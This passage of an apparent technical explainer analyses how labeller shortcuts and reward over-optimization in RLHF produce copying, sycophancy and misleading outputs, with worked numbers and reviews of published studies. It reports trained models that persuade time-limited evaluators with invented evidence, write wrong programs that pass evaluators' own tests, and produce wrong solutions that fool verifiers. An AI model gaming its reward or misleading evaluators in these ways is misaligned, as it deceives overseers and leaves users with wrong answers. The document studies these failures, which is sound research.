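qs + (1 − q)(1 − s) ÷ 3

We can calculate q and s from how often the members of each group agreed with one another. For happy continuations, q is 0.56 and s is 0.78, which predicts that labellers and researchers would agree 47 per cent of the time. They agreed 44 per cent of the time, well within the uncertainty. For summaries, q is 0.65 and s is 0.77, which predicts 53 per cent agreement, but they agreed only 38 per cent of the time. This shortfall is about two and a half times its uncertainty, so labellers and researchers probably did have different favourites on many of the summaries. But the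 result depends on a very simple model of how people choose, and 100 questions is a small sample.

It also doesn't show what rule the labellers used. The base model wrote all the summaries in this sample, and only about 4 per cent of its Reddit sentences were exact copies, so many questions would have contained no copied sentence. Labellers may have favoured longer summaries or ones that borrowed phrases from the post, or they may have had a different idea of what makes a summary useful.

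There is even less evidence that the labellers were in a hurry. Ziegler and colleagues published no labelling times, and inferred haste from the labellers' choices and from how quickly a summary can be checked for copying. A slow, careful labeller who strongly disliked invented facts could have made the same choices. The researchers blamed online data collection for letting the habit of favouring copied text go unnoticed.

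The existing checks may also have encouraged labellers to favour copied text. Scale AI tested freelancers on questions where several trusted labellers had agreed. People agree most easily when one answer stands out, as a copied summary does among three dubious paraphrases. If many of the test questions were like this, the tests would have kept the freelancers who favoured copies and removed some who didn't. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how often the test questions contained copied sentences.

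## How a labeller shortcut becomes the learned goal

A policy can end up copying most of the time even if most of the labels come from careful judges who dislike copying. The worked example below uses made-up numbers to show how.

### When the preference reverses

Suppose the housing association's labellers compare two summaries of the same minutes, one copied and one paraphrased. Careful judges pick the copy 40 per cent of the time, because it often misses the main decision. But in a share q of the judgments, the labeller is in a hurry and simply picks the copy. The copy then wins with probability

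P(copy wins) = q + 0.4(1 − q)

The copy's win rate reaches 50 per cent when q is 1/6. Above that, the labels favour copies even though the careful judges don't. If q is 0.3, the copy wins 58 per cent of the time.

A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the copy above the paraphrase by log(0.58 ÷ 0.42), or +0.32. With labels from careful judges alone, the gap would be log(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or −0.41. The shortcut reverses the sign even though 70 per cent of the judgments were careful.

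The shortcut can most easily reverse the majority preference when careful judges are almost evenly split. If careful judges picked the copy 20 per cent of the time, the shortcut would have to account for more than 37.5 per cent of all judgments for the copy to win a majority, and for more than half if careful judges never picked it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a more general version of this calculation. They consider labellers under sustained strain, for example from reading a lot of distressing material, who may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If a share f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of a certain choice by δ, the average probability of that choice across all labels rises by f × δ. In the association's case, f is 0.3 and δ is 0.6 (from 40 per cent to 100),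 so the average rises by 18 percentage points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of strain as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

### Random error and shared error

If the hurried labellers flip a coin instead of picking the copy, the copy wins 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 43 per cent of the time, and the reward gap is −0.28. The reward model underestimates how much careful judges prefer the paraphrase, but still scores the paraphrase higher. Even if 90 per cent of the judgments were coin flips, the copy would win only 49 per cent of the time. The association would need about 10,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split, but with enough labels its reward model would still score the paraphrase higher.

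Collecting more labels doesn't correct the shortcut, and only gives a more precise estimate of the copy's 58 per cent win rate. Taking the majority of three labellers makes the problem worse, because a vote strengthens whichever preference is already ahead, and the copy's win rate rises to 62 per cent. With coin flips instead of the shortcut, the same vote lowers the copy's win rate from 43 per cent to 40, which is what a single careful judge would give.

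This calculation assumes that each labeller takes the shortcut independently. But some minutes may be so long that every labeller takes it, while all of them judge the other minutes carefully. If 30 per cent of the minutes are that long, a majority of three labellers picks the copy 55 per cent of the time. The association would need nine labellers per comparison to bring this below half, and the majority would still be wrong about the long minutes.

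A bias is also harder to measure when labellers work under the same conditions. In one example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, and the judgments of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but it raises the standard error of a percentage near 50 from 1.6 points to about 7, so a survey of all 1,000 could easily miss a bias of 3 points.

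### From a mild preference to a habit

Training the policy can greatly strengthen a 58 per cent preference for copying. Under the formula for the best possible policy, training multiplies the odds of copying by exp(gap ÷ β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the base model copies in 10 per cent of its outputs, which is odds of 1 to 9. A gap of +0.32 multiplies those odds by about 25, giving 25 to 9, so the policy copies in about 74 per cent of its outputs. The careful judges' reward would multiply the original odds by 0.017, and copying would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

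| Source of the labels | Copy wins | Reward gap | Copying by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judges only | 40% | −0.41 | 0.2% |
| 30% coin flips | 43% | −0.28 | 0.7% |
| 30% shortcuts | 58% | +0.32 | 74% |
| 30% shortcuts, majority of three | 62% | +0.49 | 93% |

The effect is this large because exp(gap) is the odds in the labels, and dividing the gap by 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. So labels that favour the copy by 1.38 to 1 increase the odds of copying by a factor of 1.38¹⁰. Much smaller biases also matter. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the bias moves a preference from 50 per cent to 53. With β at 0.1, that would raise copying from 10 per cent to 27.

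The KL penalty does little to stop this. Going from 10 per cent copies to 74 per cent moves the policy only 1.15 nats from the base model, if the proportions within each kind of summary stay the same. The policy gains 0.21 in average score and loses 0.11 to the penalty.

The example assumes that there are only two kinds of summary, each with a single score, that training reaches the optimum, and that nobody rescales the reward. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which would reduce copying, but rescaling could greatly increase it. If copying were the only difference between summaries, the scaling that Ziegler and colleagues used would stretch any gap between the two scores, however small, to 3.3, and the best policy would copy either almost always or almost never. Real summaries also differ in other ways that affect their scores, so rescaling would stretch the gap less, or even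 shrink it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about scale. Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair of outputs identically can still produce different policies. The example therefore can't predict the copying rates OpenAI observed in 2019.

Rejection sampling doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards or on β. If copies always score higher, it picks a copy from any batch of outputs that contains one, however small the gap in score. With a base model that copies 10 per cent of the time, that happens in 65 per cent of batches of ten and 96 per cent of batches of 30.

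### Outputs with more than two scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result without assuming there are only two scores. They study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their first theorem applies to any behaviour. For copying, it implies that the best policy copies more than the base model exactly when the average of exp(score ÷ β) over the base model's outputs is higher for copied summaries than for the rest. If the base model never copies, training towards the reward can't introduce copying, however high copied summaries score.

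High scores dominate this average when β is small. Suppose 90 per cent of copies each beat a paraphrase 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent leave out the vote on the rent increase and lose 99 per cent of the time. Copies win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly below the paraphrase's because the bad copies score so low. Very light training would therefore reduce copying a little. With β at 0.1, however, the good copies dominate and copying rises from 10 per cent to 85. A light test run could therefore wrongly suggest that training reduces copying.

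Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's preferences predict the effect of optimizing against it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. They then picked the highest-scoring of N replies from an ordinary model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. These experiments started with finished reward models, so they support the amplification step but don't test whether labellers' choices caused the preference.

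### Why held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the fault

Engineers usually test a reward model on *held-out* comparisons, which they set aside before training. In the association's case, the same labellers made these comparisons using the same shortcut. A reward model that always prefers the copy correctly predicts 58 per cent of the held-out choices between a copy and a paraphrase, compared with 42 per cent for one that always prefers the paraphrase, as the careful judges usually do. An engineer who chooses the more accurate model will therefore choose the one that learned the shortcut.

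The final evaluation has the same problem if the labellers also run it. Suppose they compare summaries from the policy, which copies 74 per cent of the time, with summaries from the base model, which copies 10 per cent. If they split evenly when both summaries are copied or neither is, they prefer the policy 55 per cent of the time, and the association would see a modest improvement. Careful judges would prefer the policy only 44 per cent of the time, so they would rate it worse than the base model.

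Careful labels for the held-out comparisons would expose the shortcut in this example, but a fixed test set contains only outputs collected earlier, and training may lead the policy to write others. Lamparth and colleagues studied attempts to remove a single bias from a reward model. They proved that no score on a fixed set of outputs can guarantee that an attempt worked rather than redirected the policy towards another bias, even if the evaluator knows the true reward for every output in the set.

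### Over-optimization is a different fault

So far the reward model has predicted the labellers' choices perfectly, and the problem has been the choices themselves. *Over-optimization* happens when the reward model predicts those choices incorrectly. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some outputs higher than the labellers would, and a policy trained for long enough learns to produce those outputs.

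In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured this with an early version of their reward model. They trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimization, but with further optimization their preference fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. One policy ended up 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 1.15 nats in the copying example.

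ROUGE had the same problem. When the researchers picked the best of N summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they picked by a reward model's score.

The 2020 experiment could detect the decline because the labellers themselves saw it. If they had been judging by a shortcut and the policy had learned it, they would have kept approving the outputs. Asking the same labellers again can therefore catch over-optimization, but someone else has to judge the outputs to catch a shortcut that the policy learned from them.

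Comparisons by people are too expensive for measuring such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on these labels and optimized against them. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

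best of n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first term is the gain, and the second is the loss from over-optimization. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = a ÷ (2b), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the gain has gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

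Larger reward models had a smaller b in both formulas, and more comparisons generally led to less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. At the same distance from the initial policy, runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

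A policy's actual quality may fall short of its predicted quality for two main reasons. The first is random error in the reward model. Choosing high-scoring outputs also selects outputs whose scores are too high by chance, so the policy improves, but less than predicted. The second is that the policy moves beyond the outputs the reward model learned from, which makes the policy worse. For example, if longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

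New comparisons of the latest policy's outputs can correct this second kind of error. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. But if the labellers pick copied text, each new round of comparisons trains the reward model to favour it again.

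*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended these curves to direct preference optimization and similar methods. Policies trained this way also over-optimize, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. They derive a rule that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

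√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL. With little movement, K limits the gain and more labels don't help. Once K exceeds about log M, the data limits the gain, and moving further risks over-optimization. Taken literally, the rule implies that twelve times as many comparisons, 60,000 instead of 5,000, would raise the limit from the data by only about 14 per cent. The researchers tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. It also held when they added random errors to the labels.

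The effect of optimization on quality depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the outputs that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount, which causes no decline because the ranking is still correct. In the association's example, where summaries differ only in whether they are copied, quality by the careful judges' standard falls from the start, without rising first.

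Experiments with a gold model can't show what happens when labellers share a shortcut, because the gold model's choices count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They describe a second source of over-optimization, a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A larger reward model or more comparisons would reduce the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but could make this second problem worse, because a reward model that predicts its labellers better also learns their shortcuts better.

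### Separating preferences from mistakes

If the association knew that labellers took the shortcut in 30 per cent of judgments, it could correct for it. Let c be the probability that a careful judge picks the copy. Then

c = (0.58 − q) ÷ (1 − q)

and q = 0.3 gives c = 0.4. But the association sees only that the copy won 58 per cent of the time. If nobody took the shortcut, c would be 58 per cent and careful judges would prefer copies. If q were 0.16, c would be 50 per cent, and if q were 0.5, it would be 16 per cent. All of these explanations fit the labels equally well, and more labels of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

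Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they decide, which may involve systematic mistakes. The paper shows that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, even by observing the person in many different situations. At the extreme, a labeller who wants good summaries and always chooses correctly makes the same choices as one who wants bad summaries and always chooses wrongly.

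Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simpler explanations can't distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad decisions. In the association's case, the simplest explanation is that labellers like copied text. Ordinary reward-model training makes the same assumption, because it treats any departure from the preferred choice as random.

Choosing between explanations therefore takes an assumption about which judgments show labellers' real preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observation alone can't supply it. For example, the association could assume that judgments made with plenty of time do. If unhurried labellers picked the copy 40 per cent of the time and hurried ones 58 per cent, the formula would give q = 0.3. This assumption suits summaries of minutes better than the style tasks, where the researchers may want a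 first impression.

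## What hurried or unaided labellers reward

OpenAI's researchers suspected that haste made their labellers favour copied text, but they published no labelling times. An engineer could test this by showing two similar groups of labellers the same outputs, hurrying one group, and comparing their choices. Later studies come close to this test but don't run it. Some give every judge the same short time and vary the text, and one varies how much work an answer takes. Others record only what labellers prefer, so haste is one possible reason for their results among several.

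### Judges with a few minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers under a time limit, both before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was right, given the model's choice and its argument for it. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions whose correct answers they knew.

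They trained two models on the story questions and one on programming. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong and how often they accepted a wrong output as correct.

| What the reward was based on | Errors, before | Errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
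| Stories: votes from a public chatbot website | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than a coin flip would.

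The evaluators don't seem to have been careless. On the story questions they used the full three minutes before and after the models were trained, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540). But the average story has about 5,000 tokens, which takes nearly 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of it, or search for passages that seemed to support the model's argument. The trained models supplied convincing passages, some of which were invented.

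Haste among the people who supplied the training labels can't explain the first row, because those labels came from an earlier study whose judges were asked to do their best and had no time limit. Those judges couldn't read the whole story either, although they had other information to go on. Judges who aren't allowed to see the source and judges who have no time to read it both have to rely partly on how plausible the argument sounds.

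The programming task shows a shortcut more directly. In a pilot study, the students mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between two students' judgments. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

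In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and found a simpler reason why the models learned to argue for wrong answers. During training, the code cut the stories to about 480 tokens before giving them to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check the answer. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the website votes. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, and made it give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

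They repeated only this one experiment, and without human evaluators. In the programming experiment, they found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain that model. People given three minutes still accepted many wrong answers, but the criticism makes the study weak evidence that ordinary training, with the full source available, would produce answers like these.

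Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, set a stricter limit. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem, without a calculator or scratch paper. The sample task they print has about 240 words plus some long sums, and takes about a minute just to read. They kept the time short deliberately, and the instructions warned contractors that they might not have time to read everything.

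After removing four contractors who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgments. Contractors reliably told right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from a model that OpenAI had trained only to get the right answer. That model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible. The researchers graph these accuracies but don't give the exact numbers.

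They also trained a model to write correct solutions that a much smaller model could recognize as correct. As the model went through several rounds of training, contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's, although the new solutions were right more often. The time limit stayed at 45 seconds, so the number of mistakes people make under a limit depends heavily on how the text is written.

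The same model also learned to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller one, and contractors found these harder to catch with each round. This result comes from a pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

Neither study had a group that judged the same outputs without a time limit. The answer key for the story questions came from people who had no limit, but each answer combined three to five people's judgments, and those people were answering the question rather than evaluating a model's argument. Both studies show that people who are short of time can be misled, but not how many mistakes more time would have prevented.

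### When one answer takes more work

People can also take shortcuts without a time limit, if one answer takes less work than another. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from it, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Participants had to decide whether each figure was correct. Half of them could reject a figure just by clicking "incorrect", while the others also had to find and type in the right one.

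Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures, as we would expect if some of them were avoiding the extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. Accuracy was about the same in both groups after statistical adjustment for age, attitudes and other differences.

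The extra work therefore changed people's answers without making them less accurate overall. This depended on the mix of questions, since the suggested figure was right in three of the seven tables that counted towards the result and wrong in the other four. If all the figures had been wrong, accepting more of them could only have lowered accuracy. Similarly, a labeller who favours copied summaries will do well on some texts and badly on others.

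The housing association could create this imbalance by accident if its form required a written explanation whenever a labeller said that a summary had left out something important. A labeller who wants to avoid writing will overlook omissions, which are the usual fault of copied summaries. Without such a rule, picking either summary takes one click, and the extra work is in the checking, which the form doesn't record.

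Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10 per cent. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Perhaps the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach, or perhaps participants were already trying as hard as they could.

### Confidence, length and agreement

A labeller may pick a confident answer because it sounds better or because confidence makes it seem more accurate, and only the second reason is a shortcut. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked people to evaluate generated answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, which could be a matter of taste. But assertiveness also affected which errors they judged an answer to contain. Taste can't explain this second result, because a mistaken date is equally wrong however confidently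 it is stated.

The overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models disproportionately more assertive. Their conclusions are about the effect of tone, and they didn't compare hurried judges with unhurried ones.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment that did record response times. Its 1,364 participants answered questions over ten rounds, and some then saw a language model's answer, with or without the model's stated confidence. Among participants who saw both, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 per cent, but average confidence rose from 69 to 85 per cent. Over the rounds, this group became faster than the others at giving an initial answer, before seeing the model's.

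One explanation is that participants put less effort into their first answer because they expected help. If so, labellers may answer quickly because they trust the model, and an engineer who finds that quick labellers favour confident answers can't assume that speed caused the preference.

Length is even harder to classify, because a longer answer often does contain more. The labellers in the 2020 summarization project rated longer summaries higher, partly because they covered more of the article. But a labeller who assumes that the longer of two answers is more thorough, when both contain the same information, is taking a shortcut. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer answers of lower quality. The decline shows that length had stopped being useful, but the reward model may have exaggerated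 a sensible preference, so it doesn't prove that the voters were taking a shortcut.

Formatting raises the same difficulty. Headings and lists help a reader find things, but they also make an answer look organized to somebody who hasn't read it. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to format the same text in two ways and check whether labellers' preference changes when they have time to read both versions.

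A labeller may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that several widely used assistants were sycophantic, and that people in existing comparison data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since users are often right and a kind reply can be better than a blunt one. It becomes a shortcut when a labeller who is supposed to judge whether the answer is true treats agreement as evidence that it is.

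Sharma and colleagues also showed that a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the model was prompted to do so. The test therefore shows what people may accept, but the comparison data are better evidence of what labellers have rewarded.

According to OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to its widely used GPT-4o model, quick ratings by users contributed to the model's flattery. Such ratings can reward flattery even when nobody is short of time, because users are rating responses to their own ideas and usually have no duty to check the responses. A paid labeller reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the agreement. Chandna and colleagues accept that products trained on user feedback have learned to mislead people, but say that training on paid annotators' judgments is importantly different.

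### Pay and working conditions

A labeller who earns a fixed amount per task can earn more per hour by working faster. Beck and colleagues paid £1.95 for ten tables, which took participants about nine minutes on average, not counting the instructions, or nearly £13 an hour. Somebody who took half as long would have earned twice as much per hour, but participants often spent longer on a table than the researchers had expected, and some wrote to say they found the work interesting.

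Wen and colleagues paid their freelancers $3 for a correct judgment about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one. But the questions were so hard to answer in three minutes that trying earned little extra money. Guessing would have earned $2.25 on average, while the 42.9 per cent error rate in the first row of the table works out at about $2.36. The freelancers still used all three minutes, even though this earned them only 11 cents more than an instant guess. People who do this work all day may behave differently, since these were short research projects and Kirchner and colleagues limited each contractor to four hours to prevent fatigue.

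Unpaid judges may also check answers carelessly, even though they can't earn more by hurrying. The French government runs a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors receive no payment, rankings or badges, but the site reveals the models' names after a vote, which may encourage curious visitors to vote before reading both answers properly. Wen and colleagues criticize this kind of public voting because many voters are untrained and may spend only about a minute on each evaluation.

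Labellers might also save time by asking a chatbot to choose for them. Their labels would then reflect the chatbot's shortcuts, and the developer would be paying a person's wages for AI labels. Kirchner and colleagues told their contractors not to use ChatGPT, but we can't tell from that instruction alone whether the contractors followed it.

The evidence on the more general effect of strain at work is mostly indirect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressing material could affect comparisons either because labellers carry strain over from another job, such as checking violent or abusive content for the same contractor, or because the comparisons themselves contain such material. Most public reports of psychological strain are about jobs like content checking, and there is much less direct evidence about people who compare ordinary answers.

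Comparison datasets rarely contain enough information to study how strain affects labellers' choices. They often record when a labeller made each choice, and sometimes who made it, but not how long they had been working, what they had read earlier or whether they had taken a break. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with five testable predictions, some of which require data that only the companies hold. They also list features of a model's replies that might indicate strained labellers, such as very early and strong emotional reassurance, but nobody has yet shown that these signs are reliable.

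### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Some labellers may have no opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into opinion surveys. In a 1964 study, many people answered political questions simply because they were asked, and their answers to the same questions months apart were often close to random. In other studies, people formed opinions on the spot, and the wording or order of the questions affected their answers.

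Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labellers are in a similar position when they judge unfamiliar or controversial answers, but accept that many comparisons are easier, particularly when one answer is clearly better. A labeller for the association probably has an opinion about whether a summary should mention a rent increase, but may have none about which of two accurate, similar summaries has the better tone. The labeller must still choose one on the form, and that choice trains the reward model like any other.

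The paper tests part of this argument on two existing collections of human ratings. Some raters were much less consistent than others, and their inconsistency pushed the results in particular directions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes are large, but they don't show that 18.6 per cent of the original verdicts were wrong. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, and a rater can be inconsistent because the question is difficult.

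A consistency check also wouldn't catch a labeller who always picks copied text. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if one labeller takes "helpful" in the instructions to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they can both be perfectly consistent while judging different things. They also say that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they cite this as a general observation from earlier research, and their figures on inconsistency don't measure the effect of a deadline.

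### Haste compared with other causes

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the difficulty of a table affected accuracy much more than the extra work of correcting it. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the figure was correct but recognizing this required specialist knowledge, and only 21 per cent of participants got it right. Requiring participants to enter a correct figure changed overall accuracy by two percentage points at most.

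Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the task can't have produced them. But they didn't assign the attitudes at random, so sceptical participants may have differed in other ways that affected their accuracy.

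In the same experiment, the time a participant spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for attitudes and background, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped or whether more careful people took longer.

Response times are also hard to interpret in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 450 words long. The fastest person took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of about 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. Yet removing the fastest person changed the results by about as much as removing one of several much slower people. With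 only seven raters this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support a rule that the fastest labels are the worst.

*ResponseRank* reports that response time is also a weak guide to how strongly a labeller prefers one answer. Longer texts take longer to read, and people tend to agree slightly less about them, so part of the apparent link between response time and preference strength comes from length. Discarding all quick labels might therefore mostly remove comparisons of short texts.

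Some experiments have varied how long people had to decide, though on a different task. Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people with less time relied more on an AI's initial suggestion. A hurried labeller might plausibly rely more on an easy cue too, but an AI's suggestion isn't the same as a copied sentence, and the effect may not be the same size.

A direct test on comparisons would take little labelling time. In the earlier example, hurried labellers picked the copied summary 58 per cent of the time and unhurried ones 40 per cent. With about 135 judgments from each group, that difference would be three times its standard error. At two minutes each, the 270 judgments would take nine hours, although a smaller effect would require more judgments.

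Time and difficulty are also partly the same problem, since three minutes is plenty for a short paragraph but far too little for a story that takes 16 minutes to read. Labellers who can't finish reading have to judge by something other than the full content, so a tight limit is enough to explain some shortcuts. In the 2019 summarization work, the posts and articles were at most 500 tokens long, which takes about a minute and a half to read. Labellers could have checked them, so haste is only a suspected cause of the copying, alongside the other explanations.

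## How to check labels and reward models for shortcuts

An engineer can look for a shortcut without knowing whether haste, weak outputs or the instructions caused it. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons won't reveal one, because the same labellers judged those comparisons. The checks below therefore use other judges, or texts whose quality the engineer already knows.

### Compare labellers with the people who set the task

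The people who wrote the instructions first label a sample of the comparisons themselves, without seeing what the labellers chose. Suppose two labellers agree L per cent of the time on pairs of summaries, and two researchers agree R per cent of the time. If both groups lean the same way on every comparison and differ only in random slips, a labeller and a researcher should agree about

50 + √((L − 50) × (R − 50))

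per cent of the time. If the real figure is well below this, the two groups probably favour different summaries on some of the comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries from their smaller imitation-trained model, two labellers agreed 69 per cent of the time and two researchers 73 per cent. The formula therefore gives 71 per cent for agreement between a labeller and a researcher. Labellers actually agreed with researchers 78 per cent of the time, so there was no sign that they followed a rule of their own. The 78 per cent figure may exceed 71 by chance, or because the three percentages cover somewhat different comparisons. In 2019, by contrast, labellers had agreed with one another about summaries more often than with the researchers.

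A majority vote can also help show whether labellers' errors are random or shared. Voting removes random errors but strengthens shared habits, so if most errors are random, the majority should agree with the researchers more often than a single labeller does. In the 2020 sample it did, agreeing 84 per cent of the time, give or take three points.

Good agreement between labellers and researchers can't rule out a shortcut that both use. Stiennon and colleagues trained new labellers by showing them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, which would also have passed on any bad habits. The researchers' first answers were also an inconsistent standard. They agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed.

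Some disagreements between labellers may have no right answer. In one case, labellers compared two summaries of a post about a woman who was nervous about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Four chose the summary that covered more of the post but got a detail wrong, and three chose the one that was accurate but missed the main point.

### Enter trivial outputs as contestants

A simple rule such as lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, can produce a summary without understanding the text. If labellers prefer its summaries to careful ones, either the careful summaries are worse than they look or the labellers are rewarding something superficial. On news, lead-3 beat the reference summaries partly on merit, so someone has to read a sample of its wins to see why labellers preferred them.

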